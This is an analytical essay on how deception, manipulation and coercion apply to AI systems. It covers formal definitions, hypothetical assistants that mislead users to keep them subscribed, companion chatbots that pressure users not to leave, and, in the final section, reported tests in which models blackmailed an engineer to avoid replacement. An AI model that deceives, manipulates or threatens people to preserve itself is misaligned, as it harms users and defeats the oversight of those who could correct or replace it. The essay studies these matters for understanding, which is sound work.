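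A misleading truth is a true statement made to lead the hearer to a false conclusion. In a stock example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Mary hasn't lied on the traditional definition, since she believes what she said, but if John concludes that the two haven't met, she has deceived him. Language models can also mislead with true statements. Starace and colleagues cite work by Dogra and colleagues in which models used careful phrasing to shift the interpretation of legislation while staying literally accurate.

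Carroll and colleagues describe a speaker who manipulates someone by telling the truth. He wants to keep her off a flight, so he tells her about real, recent plane crashes. Whether this is also deception depends on what she concludes and what he believes. If she decides that flying is more dangerous than driving to the same city, and he knows that it isn't, he has deceived her with a misleading truth. If he thinks the crashes show that flying is more dangerous, he has passed on an honest mistake. She might also know the statistics, draw no false conclusion, and stay home because she can't stop picturing the crashes. In that case he has frightened her without deceiving her, though he may still have manipulated her.

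### A definition for machines

All these definitions refer to what the deceiver believes or intends. In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition that replaces belief and intention with facts about behaviour, so that it can apply to a program. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) explain it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* with a small war game between a signaller and a target.

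The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 for escaping attack, and another 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

Suppose the target attacks whenever it sees a retreat. A weak signaller then scores 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends, as a strong one would. The target therefore always sees a defence. Since nine defenders in ten are strong, it does best to leave them all alone, and neither player can gain by changing strategy. But in one game out of ten, the target spares a weak opponent that it would have attacked if it had known the opponent was weak.

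The definition of deception rests on definitions of belief and intention:

- A player believes something if it acts as though it had observed that this was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that this was false. The target believes that the weak signaller is strong, because it holds back and would have attacked otherwise.
- A player intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one strategy over another. The test is to imagine that the outcome were guaranteed. A weak signaller that was certain to escape attack would retreat, and score 3 instead of 2. So it defends in order to prevent the attack.
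- One player deceives another about something if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the thing in question, and the deceiver does not believe it.

The signaller meets all three conditions for deception when it is weak. We can tell this without deciding whether the program is conscious or looking inside it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a similar view of belief, on which a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps us predict what it will do. According to the paper, a system with no beliefs can't really mislead anyone.

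The behavioural test for belief gives an odd result when a signaller defends whether it is weak or strong. Nothing it does in the game depends on its type, so by the test a weak signaller believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. The definition still works because, like Carson's, it requires only that the deceiver lack the false belief. To show that a system knows the truth, one would have to find another situation in which it acts on the truth.

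The test also does not reliably distinguish belief from fear. The traveller who knows the statistics but stays at home acts just as she would if she had learned that the plane was unsafe, and she would have boarded if she had known for certain that it would land. By the formal definition, she therefore falsely believes that the flight is dangerous and the speaker has deceived her, even though she does not believe this in the ordinary sense. So the definition will sometimes count playing on a person's emotions as deception.

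### A made-up fact, an omission and a hidden machine

Suppose Maya asks the app's assistant when her tax return is due, and it makes up a date. She believes the false date and writes it in her calendar. We can test whether the assistant intended to influence her by asking whether it would have given a different date if her next step had been fixed in advance. In an ordinary hallucination, where a model produces a plausible falsehood, it would have given the same date, so it made an error but did not deceive her. The case would be different if the assistant invented early deadlines only for customers who were about to cancel.

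*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception without reference to intention. Under its definition, an AI system deceives when its signals lead someone to form a false belief and act in a way that benefits the system. This is easier to apply because an investigator needs to establish only the false belief and the benefit. But if the made-up date happened to keep Maya subscribed for another month, this definition would seem to count it as deception, even if the assistant was just as likely to have invented a date that led her to cancel. A long run of mistakes in the company's favour would be different, and the test for intention is designed to detect that kind of pattern.

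Flattery is hard to classify. In *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* (2024), Steven Byrnes points out that a model trained on people's approval has an incentive to tell them what they want to hear. Byrnes counts this as deception only if the model knows that what it says is false or misleading. He was unsure whether the models of the time were sophisticated enough for that, and thought they might have been "sincere in their sycophancy."

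Starace and colleagues note that true statements and strategic omissions can both meet Ward's conditions for deception. The assistant's selected facts about tax fines meet them if it chose those facts to keep Maya subscribed. She comes to believe that cancelling puts her records at risk, and the assistant does not believe this.

But the definition, as Sahbane and colleagues state it, is broader than that. It requires the deceiver to cause the decision, but not the false belief behind it. For example, a buyer might wrongly believe that a used car has new brakes. The seller knows it doesn't, but she never mentions the brakes and persuades him to buy the car by offering a discount. She has intentionally caused a purchase that rests partly on a false belief she doesn't share, so by the formal definition she has deceived him. Many philosophers would say she has only withheld information, not deceived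 him.

For cases like this, Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, relies on Carson's rule that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. Nobody expects a company's own assistant to list its competitors' prices, but if Maya asks what will happen to her records after she cancels, she can expect it to mention that she can still download them.

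The same rule helps with a chatbot that hides being an AI. Suppose a support line for lonely people connects a caller to "Sam", a chatbot that listens well, gives accurate advice and never claims to be human. The caller believes she is talking to a person. If she would have said less to a machine, her false belief affects what she does. Whether Sam deceives her depends on why it doesn't tell her it is an AI. If Sam would tell callers as long as they stayed on the line anyway, it is hiding the fact to stop them from hanging up. If it never raises the subject with anyone, its silence may reflect only the operator's choice, and we should then examine the operator's intention.

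Whether silence about being an AI misleads people also depends on the setting. A human first name, a pause for typing and a remark about a long day all suggest a person, much as packing a suitcase suggests a journey. If the chat window is labelled "virtual assistant", silence would mislead almost nobody. An unlabelled window is a less clear case, and its effect will change as people get used to finding software behind it. But if the caller asks whether Sam is a real person, she plainly expects an honest answer, and the reply "I've been on this line all week" would be misleading even if true.

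### Why foresight is not enough

Byrnes defines deception by an AI as "knowingly providing" a person with false or misleading information. This is close to how the word is ordinarily used of human speakers, who foresee only a few of the effects of what they say. A very capable system might foresee many more. Suppose it tells a million people that there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. It can predict that some will expect rain for 70% of the day and that others will treat rain as certain. Rewording the forecast would help those people but confuse some others.

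Almost any answer will give somebody a new false belief about something. If the system can predict this, it knowingly provides misleading information whenever it answers, so the definition no longer separates deceptive answers from other answers. A stricter rule, that an answer deceives only if it misleads people about everything, would never apply.

Adding a condition about motive works better. A chemistry teacher tells beginners that electrons circle the nucleus like planets. She knows the picture is wrong, but uses it as a step towards a theory they can't follow yet. A salesman uses the same picture to make a worthless magnetic bracelet sound scientific. Their listeners may end up with identical false beliefs about atoms. But if everyone could already grasp the real theory, the teacher would teach that instead, while the salesman's pitch would no longer work. The forecaster is like the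 teacher, because it would give the same forecast even if nobody misread it.

Sometimes a speaker can only choose which false belief to cause. Cohen (2018) describes an official who took the minutes of the British War Cabinet during the Second World War. The ministers' talk was often incoherent, and one general tended to say China when he meant Russia. The official wrote down what he thought people had meant, and his minutes won praise for their accuracy. Cohen argues that such a person deceives nobody, provided that the literal truth would have given readers a worse overall picture of events and that they care more about that picture than about the details. The minutes would still mislead a historian studying the general's slips of the tongue. An AI system that summarises meetings makes the same kind of choice as the official.

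A drawback of requiring intention is that it excludes carelessness. A system might predict that a third of patients will misread its advice about a dose and give the advice anyway, because nothing in its training rewarded clearer wording. The system doesn't deceive them, but it is dangerous, and its developers may well be negligent. It seems better to describe the case in those terms than to stretch the word "deception" to cover it.

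Treating all influence on beliefs as suspect can also lead to bad remedies, as Sahbane and colleagues found when they compared two ways of training an honest signaller. One removes the signaller's influence on the target from the training. This worked in the war game, where the signaller learned to retreat when weak. In a second game, the signaller sees a number and the target has to bet on it, knowing only what the signaller reports. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. With its influence removed, the signaller learned nothing in this game, because it could score only by influencing the target. The other method, called shielding, checks each strategy against the definition of deception and blocks only the deceptive ones. With shielding, the signaller always reported the number correctly. Both games are simple enough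 for the program to check every possible situation, which may be impossible in realistic settings.

### Is all deception manipulation?

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, which it also is under the definitions in Google DeepMind's study. Carroll and colleagues reason that manipulation doesn't always involve false beliefs. This shows that some manipulation is not deception, but it doesn't show that all deception is manipulation, which must also be true if deception is a special case.

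The trickery account supplies a better argument. On this account, to manipulate someone is to put her in a faulty mental state. A false belief is a faulty mental state, so to deceive someone is to manipulate her. Hardly anyone would deny that a false belief is faulty, so the argument depends on whether causing a faulty state is always enough for manipulation.

Cohen (2023) argues that not all deception is manipulative. In one example, Smith has woken up in a foul mood, and a passer-by asks him whether this street leads to the market. Smith knows, but he says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He has lied, and the passer-by now has a false belief about what Smith knows, yet it sounds wrong to say that Smith manipulated him. Manipulators pay attention to their targets, work out what motivates them and involve them in some scheme, whereas Smith wanted nothing to do with the man. A customer-service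 bot that falsely answers "I have no information about that" to end a chat sooner would be a similar case.

A defender of the trickery account can accept that Smith did manipulate the passer-by, though very slightly. This reply isn't absurd, and Cohen admits that the example falls short of proof. But on this view "manipulation" covers every brush-off and fib, which is broader than how people ordinarily use the word.

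Another of Cohen's examples is less convincing. Larry makes up beautiful stories when people ask him questions, purely for his own pleasure, and doesn't care whether anyone believes him. Cohen says that Larry deceives people without trying to influence them, and so without manipulating them. But if Larry doesn't intend to cause false beliefs, then on the traditional definition he isn't deceiving anyone either.

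If Cohen is right about Smith, misleading truths are usually more manipulative than plain lies. A liar can simply say something false, but Mary and the app's assistant had to plan around how the other person would reason. Mary had to work out what John would infer from Valentino's illness, and the assistant had to select facts that would worry Maya.

Krstić and Saville (2019), in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, take the opposite view, arguing that a deceiver must manipulate the victim's response but needn't add a false premise to her reasoning. They conclude that deception of this kind is covert manipulation. Their account fits the plane crashes, where every premise is true. It fits less well with the friends who secretly steered a martini lover towards articles about calories. The friends influenced her covertly, and on some accounts manipulated her, but what she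 learned about calories was true. This would be deception only if she had a false belief about something else, perhaps about why the articles kept appearing.

### Is all manipulation deceptive?

The political theorist Robert Goodin held in 1980 that manipulation is inherently deceptive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodin tested for manipulation by checking whether an interference is deceptive and whether it goes against what the person would presumably want. Radim Bělohrad gave a fuller argument in 2019, which Cohen (2023) reconstructs in two premises. The first is that manipulators always hide their true intentions. The second is that hiding an intention deceives the other person by giving them a false belief about one's state of mind.

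The claim that manipulators always hide their intentions conflicts with some familiar cases. A mother dislikes a small decision that her adult daughter has made about her own life, so she brings up everything she suffered as a parent. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing but gives in anyway. In another example, which Cohen takes from Barnhill, a couple are arguing about whether to go camping when one calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The other parent isn't fooled, but now has to go or disappoint the children.

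Bělohrad replies that even when the target sees through the tactic, the manipulator couldn't announce it and still succeed. Cohen doubts that this is the right test, since guilt can work on someone who knows where it comes from. Gregory Whitfield's related proposal requires only that the manipulator be able to plausibly deny the intention, but a teenager nagging for a phone has no need to deny anything.

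Cohen also mentions placebo pills that doctors openly describe as placebos, which can still help patients. This example is weaker because a patient who agrees to the treatment after an honest explanation has arguably not been manipulated.

Bělohrad's other reply is that open pressure of this kind is really coercion. Susser and colleagues say something similar about guilt that a person can't resist, and the claim is no more plausible here. Cohen writes that drug companies often choose attractive sales representatives to flatter doctors with attention. The doctors know why, and the tactic still sells drugs, but it would be strange to call this coercion. People can also usually resist an influence more easily once they notice it, so a tactic that coerced people openly ought to coerce them even more when hidden.

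The guilt trip and camping trip examples are enough to defeat the argument. Cohen also attacks the other premise, but here the case is less clear. Nicole was about to buy a shelf when she remembered that her neighbour Isaac, who has been feeling worthless since a stroke, used to be proud of his carpentry. She visits him and says she really needs a new shelf, and he eagerly offers to build one. He thinks she came for help, but she wants to raise his spirits. Cohen says Nicole manipulated Isaac without deceiving him, because what she said was true and neighbours don't owe each other an account of their motives.

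But the plan depends on Isaac's mistake. If he knew the visit was a kindness, it would do much less for his pride. Nicole has intentionally caused a false belief, which is all that Carson's definition requires, and many people would call this a kind deception. Cohen's general point that people may keep their reasons to themselves is more convincing. A shopper who doesn't tell the shopkeeper why he wants a hammer hasn't deceived anyone.

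### Feeding false content or disturbing judgment

Cohen (2018) proposes a way to distinguish deception from manipulation if neither is a type of the other. On this account, both can produce false beliefs, but deception feeds false content to a person whose judgment is working normally, while manipulation interferes with the judgment itself.

Cohen's first example is a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. As the company intended, customers come to believe, falsely, that the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. But a colour is neither true nor false. In the second example, someone selling a house fills it with the scent of pine, and buyers overvalue the house. In the third, a shop advertises a discount for cash while its neighbour advertises an equal surcharge for credit cards, and customers wrongly infer that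 the first shop is cheaper. All three are deceptions on the traditional definition, but Cohen calls them manipulation because nobody communicated anything false.

Cohen counts a true sentence as false content if a competent listener would ordinarily take it to imply something untrue, so Mary deceived John. By this standard, the plane crash example may or may not involve deception. If the traveller asks whether her flight is safe and the speaker answers with a list of crashes, he deceives her by implying that it isn't. If he instead leaves the news coverage playing while she packs, he is manipulating her but not deceiving her, because he implies nothing and relies on vivid pictures to distort her sense of the risk.

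The classification matters morally because Cohen holds that deceiving someone is normally worse than manipulating them. On this view, people have a duty not to communicate falsehoods, but at most a weaker duty to make sure that others reason well about what they hear. A company that had to explain the possible effect of every colour, box and brand name would overwhelm its customers with disclosures. Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, replies that Cohen's "non-deceptive manipulation" is even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online, and proposes a rival definition of deception based on evidence. If Fallis is right about the frequency, many deliberate attempts to cause false beliefs would fall into Cohen's less serious category.

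Krstić rejected Cohen's argument in a 2024 critique. The argument is strongest if compromising someone's reasoning is always manipulation, giving her misleading evidence is always deception, and no act can be both. Without that assumption, there is much less reason to abandon the traditional definition, under which the blue pills are simply deceptive. Many real cases combine the two. For example, the assistant's facts about tax fines falsely imply that Maya's records are at risk, and they also alarm her so that she doesn't stop to ask about downloads.

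In 2018 Cohen favoured treating deception as a subset of manipulation, though the argument didn't depend on this. By 2023 Cohen had concluded that the two only partly overlap. This seems right, even without the distinction between content and judgment. The mother's guilt trip shows that manipulation can be open, and Smith's brush-off suggests that deception needn't be manipulative.

### A truthful assistant with a hidden sponsor

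Suppose Maya stops using her budgeting app and asks a general-purpose assistant which one to use next. The assistant compares four apps, gets every price and feature right, and recommends one. It doesn't mention that the maker of that app pays the assistant's operator for each new customer.

Under Carson's rule, the silence is deceptive if Maya could clearly expect to be told about the payment. An operator that advertises independent advice has in effect promised to tell her. If she had asked on the app maker's own website, she would have known whose interests the answer served. A general-purpose assistant that promises nothing is a harder case, but people who ask for a recommendation usually assume it was chosen for their benefit. The formal definition adds a test of motive, which is whether the system or the operator would have disclosed the payment if Maya were certain to choose the sponsored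 app anyway.

Bělohrad would say that the concealed purpose makes the recommendation deceptive, but that holds only where people can expect disclosure. Even if the recommendation is deceptive, it may not be manipulative. Suppose the sponsored app is the best one for Maya, and the assistant would have recommended it without the payment. She may have a false belief about who is paying, but she chose the app for its price and features, which are good reasons. On the trickery account, the false belief could still make this manipulation. On Renzo's account, manipulation depends on how she responds to her reasons, so this probably isn't manipulation.

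Now suppose that the payment affects which facts the assistant mentions. It reports two security breaches at a rival company and leaves out a similar one at the sponsor. Every sentence is still true, but Maya concludes that the sponsored app has the better security record. The assistant has deceived her, and on most accounts it has also manipulated her.

Finally, suppose the assistant discloses the payment in its first line. It then reminds Maya of what she told it last month, that her brother ran up debts by putting things off, and asks whether she wants to end up like him. Maya knows who is paying and what the assistant is trying to get her to do. She also knows that a week spent comparing apps won't put her in debt, but she is ashamed, and she signs up. Nothing is hidden from her and she has no false belief, so by Goodin's test this would not be manipulation, although most people would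 say it is.

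## Coercion, and when pressure becomes a threat

Susser and colleagues classify awkward cases of open pressure, such as guilt trips, as coercion, and so does Bělohrad. Philosophers who write about coercion itself mostly leave these cases out. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on coercion sets aside disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling at the start, to keep to the sense that political philosophers have traditionally used. The entry stipulates this sense without arguing for it, and some writers use the word more broadly, as John Stuart Mill did when he wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion." Whether a guilt trip can coerce anyone depends on what turns pressure into coercion.

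### Nozick's conditions

Most modern work starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The encyclopedia simplifies Nozick's definition to six conditions. Applied to the lockout, the company coerces Maya into keeping her subscription if and only if:

- it aims to keep her from cancelling;
- it communicates a claim to her;
- according to the claim, it will respond to a cancellation by doing something that makes cancelling less attractive to her than staying;
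- she finds the claim credible;
- she doesn't cancel;
- part of her reason is to make the company less likely to do what it announced.

These conditions cover threats but not physical force. Whether they are met depends on how Maya responds and why. If she cancels anyway, the company has only tried to coerce her. Kiener describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity for the robber, so the robber has not coerced him.

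Some philosophers argue that a threat can be coercion even if it fails. Whether it works may depend only on the victim's mood, and the person making it has done the same thing either way. Several writers therefore use "coercion" for the completed act and "coerciveness" for a quality of the attempt. This distinction is useful for tests of AI models, which may record only that a model made a threat, not whether the threat worked.

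Nozick sets no minimum for how bad the threatened consequence must be. If the assistant threatened to send Maya one extra advertisement and this changed her decision, she would count as coerced. Allen Wood, whose definition Carroll and colleagues use, defines coercion as limiting a person's acceptable choices to a single option. This excludes the advertisement, but it doesn't mention threats, so it could include a locked door or an alternative that somebody has hidden. Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion*, which the encyclopedia treats as the current standard, requires both a threat and the lack of a reasonable alternative.

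### Threats, offers and baselines

In both a threat and an offer, one person says that what he does will depend on what the other does. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or, as the encyclopedia points out, from a drug company. To tell threats from offers, we compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, which is the situation she would otherwise be in or is entitled to. Someone who refuses a robber gets hurt, and people can normally keep their money without getting hurt, so the robber is making a threat. Someone who refuses a travel agent gets no holiday, which is what normally happens to people who don't pay for one, so the agent is making an offer.

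This works as long as people agree about the baseline. Suppose Maya's contract promises departing customers a free copy of their records, but for years the company has charged all of them $60 for it. Maya needs the copy and no longer needs the app. The assistant proposes that she stay three more months at $10 a month, after which the copy will be free. If she leaves today, she pays the $60.

She would rather stay than leave, because staying costs $30 and leaving costs $60. On the statistical baseline, which is what normally happens, leaving costs $60 with or without the proposal. Refusing makes her no worse off and accepting saves her $30, so the proposal is an offer. On the moral baseline, which is what ought to happen, leaving costs nothing. Refusing leaves her $60 worse off than she should be, so the same proposal is a threat. Even if she accepts, she pays $30 for something the company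 already owed her.

In Nozick's own example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day he says that he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and most people would say that the owner coerces the slave. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines give different results, we should use the one that the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, and Maya would prefer the contract.

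Michael Gorr replied that if preferences matter when the baselines disagree, they should also matter when the baselines agree. But then ordinary bills would count as threats, because most people would like free electricity, and if that is the baseline, a supplier who cuts off customers for not paying is threatening them.

Joel Feinberg tried several baselines for telling threats from offers and found that none always gives the right answer. *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a course handout on Feinberg's account, illustrates this with another of Nozick's cases. A swimmer is drowning, and a man in a boat will rescue her only if she promises him $10,000. She would have drowned if he had never come by, so compared with that outcome, he is making her an offer. But he ought to rescue her for nothing, so on the moral baseline he is threatening to let her die.

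Wertheimer mostly uses the moral baseline, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* adds that he allows for several baselines and lets the choice depend on what is at issue. A proposal is a threat if refusing would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be. It coerces her if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in, which depends partly on what the other person demands. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but he could still reasonably refuse to commit murder. On this test, the $60 fee is a threat, but it probably doesn't coerce Maya, who could pay it and demand a refund, though a $6,000 fee might coerce her.

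The moral baseline gives the best results in these cases, but it makes every dispute about coercion partly a dispute about rights. A police officer who tells an armed man to drop his gun or be shot may be acting rightly, yet the officer still seems to be coercing him. The moral baseline is also hard to apply to some newer products. Suppose a companion app announces that it will delete the character a man has talked to every evening for two years unless he buys the premium plan. This is a threat if the baseline is what he has had for those two years. Whether it is a threat on the moral baseline depends on whether the company owes him continued access, which is far from obvious.

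David Zimmerman argued that offers can coerce too, if the person making the offer is also blocking something better. An employer might offer starvation wages to a destitute man on an island while preventing anyone from building boats. A milder case would be an app that stopped rivals from importing its customers' records, then offered those customers a discount for staying. According to the encyclopedia, the coercion in such cases lies in the blocking rather than the offer. This seems right, because the discount would be harmless if customers could take their records elsewhere.

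### Why a coerced person may be reasoning well

Mark Fowler suggests that when people say a robber left them no choice, they mean that refusing would have been contrary to practical reason. They rarely mean that they were unable to refuse. A shop assistant who empties the till at gunpoint has understood the situation, compared the outcomes and chosen the better one.

Good advice often undoes manipulation, but it doesn't free a person from a real threat. A calm, well-informed friend would tell the shop assistant to hand over the money, and would tell Maya to pay if she really needed the locked records. If the AI had pleaded loneliness instead, the friend would tell her to cancel.

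Harry Frankfurt disagreed, arguing that a threat coerces only if it creates such a strong desire to avoid the penalty that the victim is moved to give in whether or not she thinks doing so is reasonable. He wanted to explain why coerced people aren't morally responsible for what they do. Some victims do panic, and we may excuse them for that. But most people can respond to a threat deliberately, and then the better defence is usually that giving in was justified. Few other philosophers think a threat must overwhelm the victim's will to count as coercion.

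Coercion is useful to the coercer partly because the victim reasons well. Carroll and colleagues suggest that coercion can attract an artificial agent because its results are potentially more certain. Whether a guilt trip works depends on the target's temperament, but almost anyone will give up a small thing to keep a large one. The same reasoning can also protect people, because a coercer has much less reason to threaten someone he knows will never give in.

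### From request to compulsion

Feinberg used a single scale of force to order the ways of getting someone to act. The table's descriptions of what happens to a person's alternatives follow the handout, and its examples come from Maya's case.

| Technique, from most to least forceful | What happens to the alternative | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion proper | It becomes impossible | The app has no way to cancel |
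| Compulsive pressure | It becomes very difficult | Maya can cancel only by telephone, after an hour on hold |
| Coercion proper | A threat makes it unreasonable to choose | The lockout, when the app has the only copies and her return is due |
| Coercive pressure | A threat makes it costly, but she can still choose it | The lockout, when she has her own copies |
| Manipulation and persuasion | It stays the same, but her beliefs or preferences change | The plea of loneliness; the fair comparison |
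| Enticement | It stays the same, and she gets a new option | Half price for three months |
| Simple request | Nothing | "Please stay" |

Feinberg drew the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act somewhere around manipulation and persuasion. To measure the pressure of a threat, he subtracted what the person would lose by complying from what she would lose if the threat were carried out. In the example of the fee, that is $60 minus $30, or $30. The result is the same on both baselines, so Maya feels the same pressure whether we call the proposal a threat or an offer, but the baseline determines whether she has a complaint against the company.

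According to the handout, pressure becomes coercion proper when the threatened consequence is worse for the person than complying. That threshold seems too low. If someone would mind a friend's brief annoyance twice as much as pouring a cup of coffee, the friend coerces her by threatening to be annoyed unless she pours one. A definition that also requires the person to have no acceptable alternative avoids this result, because she can easily put up with an annoyed friend.

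How bad a threatened outcome is also depends on the person being threatened. Feinberg imagined a man with a pathological terror of being patted on the back. Someone who knows this threatens to pat him unless he signs away most of his property, and he signs. By his own standards he had no acceptable alternative, but a court that asked what a reasonable person would fear might disagree. Feinberg thought that when only the threatened person's interests are at stake, that person's own standards should apply. This case is coercion, and it is also manipulation in Rudinow's sense, because the threat works only by playing on a weakness. A chatbot that has heard about a user's fears for months would be well placed to make threats of this kind.

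Michael Kligman and Charles Culver propose an objective threshold, under which pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist. This works well for the coffee and the advertisement, but taken alone it would also make some generous offers coercive. No rational person would turn down a million dollars for moving a chair, yet we wouldn't call that offer coercion. We therefore have to use the baseline first to decide whether the proposal is a threat, and then ask whether a rational person could be expected to resist it.

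Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who will be upset if his patient refuses a drug, and their example is a good test of this procedure. If he will only frown, the patient loses nothing she was entitled to, and most patients could put up with it. The three call this kind of pressure manipulation. But a patient may reasonably worry that an annoyed doctor will return her calls more slowly. If he lets her believe this, he is threatening to give her worse care than he owes her. If she is also very ill and has no other doctor, she may have no reasonable way to refuse. The doctor might use the same words in both cases, so a transcript would not settle whether he coerced her.

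### Emotional blackmail, nagging, obstruction and bluffs

In emotional blackmail, someone threatens to withdraw affection or friendship. For example, Irving tells Tonya he will stop being her friend unless she changes her plans. Friendships normally survive such disagreements, so on the statistical baseline this is a threat. But Irving has a right to choose his friends, so on the moral baseline it may not be one. Whichever baseline we use, this is usually pressure rather than coercion, because Tonya could reasonably be expected to give up a friend who behaves like this.

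The threatened loss can be much worse. Mark, the terrible cook, really will injure himself unless Carola eats his lunch, and nobody could reasonably expect her to let that happen. This looks like coercion, even though Mark is threatening to harm himself. If it is, that helps explain why the trickery and reasons accounts of manipulation fit the case poorly. It is less clear whether cases between Irving's and Mark's are coercive. Kiener reports a debate about whether relatives' expectations can coerce someone into donating a kidney, since the person may see no morally acceptable way to refuse.

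Nagging also has the form of a threat, because the requests will continue until the other person agrees. Each request is a minor annoyance, so the pressure comes from the total. If giving in to a child is 20 times as bad for a parent as hearing one request, the child has to convince the parent that at least 20 more are coming. Nagging almost never amounts to coercion, because nearly all parents have an acceptable alternative, which is to forbid the subject. It becomes manipulation if the child is relying on the parent being too tired to think.

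Obstructed cancellation is different because it requires no threat. Carroll and colleagues mention "roach motel" subscriptions, which are easy to start and much harder to cancel. Nozick's conditions require the company to make a claim about what it will do, and here it only offers a phone number and a queue. On Feinberg's scale this is compulsive pressure, like a door that sticks. An hour on hold is a nuisance for most people, but someone who works during office hours and can't make private calls may be effectively unable to cancel, even though nobody has coerced her in Nozick's sense.

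A bluffed threat is both deception and coercion. Suppose the company has no technical way to lock Maya out, but its assistant says that it will, and she stays. All six of Nozick's conditions hold, because they require only that she find the claim credible. The traditional definition of deception also fits, since the company has intentionally given her a false belief. Wood's definition is harder to apply, because Maya never lost an option and could have cancelled without penalty. It would include bluffs only if it referred to the choices a person reasonably believes she has.

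That seems the better reading. A man who hands his wallet to someone with a toy pistol has reasoned as well as he would have if the pistol were real, and it would be strange to say the robber only tricked him. Unlike a real lockout, a bluff stops working once Maya learns the truth.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues' audit of companion apps provides the most detailed evidence on how commercial chatbots put pressure on people. For each of the six apps, two of the researchers sorted the chatbot's 200 replies to a goodbye into six tactics.

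The rates varied widely between apps. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Together, these five apps did so in 374 of 1,000 replies. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did, so a chatbot can evidently keep people company without resisting when they leave.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye, and received either a neutral goodbye or a reply from the audit that used one of the tactics. An on-screen button let them end the conversation. After the neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. The table shows how long they stayed after each of the other replies and classifies each reply using the definitions above.

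| Tactic and example | Share of the 374 replies | Average time after the reply | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | Mild pressure; manipulation if it creates guilt that doesn't fit the situation |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | Emotional blackmail in form; also deception if the user believes the chatbot will suffer |
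| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | Pressure, by making it feel rude to leave |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | An offer in form; deception if there is nothing to say, and manipulation if the chatbot holds something back to keep the user |
| Restraint: the chatbot "grabs" the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | Pretended force; a bluff only if the user believes it |
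| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Mild obstruction |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have combined tactics. None of the tactics is coercion. The restraint message ("No, you're not going") uses the language of force, but participants could leave by pressing a button and confirming, and nothing would happen to them if they did. One participant who received it asked, "Are you threatening me?" It wasn't a threat, because it didn't announce a consequence that she could believe in. An app that penalized users for leaving, such as by deleting the character, would be much closer to coercion.

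Feinberg's scale ranks tactics by force, which is a poor guide to how well they work. The tactic that kept people longest put the least pressure on them. Participants sent an average of 3.6 further messages after the promise of one more thing, compared with 0.23 after the neutral goodbye. Curiosity explained much of this effect. When the experiment was repeated with 1,160 people, the tactic worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15.

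The extra time also doesn't mean people had changed their minds about leaving. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had written back, and in about three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many replied out of politeness. Others were annoyed, and anger helped explain the additional messages. Guilt did not explain any of the effects, but De Freitas and colleagues had expected little guilt after one short chat with an unfamiliar character. Someone who has confided in the same character for a year might feel more guilt.

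In a last experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies, and they rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. On a 100-point scale, the average intention to stop using the app was 74 after the restraint message, 70 after the needy one and 46 after the neutral one. It was 43 after the promise of one more thing, about the same as after the neutral goodbye. A company that wanted to keep customers without annoying them would therefore choose the tactic that looks least like a threat.

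### Models that blackmail

Fortune (2025) reported on simulated tests in which AI models made real threats, announcing a harm and making it depend on what someone did. In the best-known scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an engineer's affair if a plan to take it offline and replace it went ahead. Most of the other companies' models did the same when researchers put them in that position. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

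The model clearly meets Nozick's conditions about the coercer. It aims to stop the engineer from replacing it, tells him what it will do otherwise, and threatens something he has good reason to fear. It doesn't need to deceive him or confuse his judgment. If he cares more about keeping the secret than about replacing the model, he could give in and still be reasoning well. But the reported rates count threats, and on the majority view coercion must succeed, so the rates measure attempted coercion.

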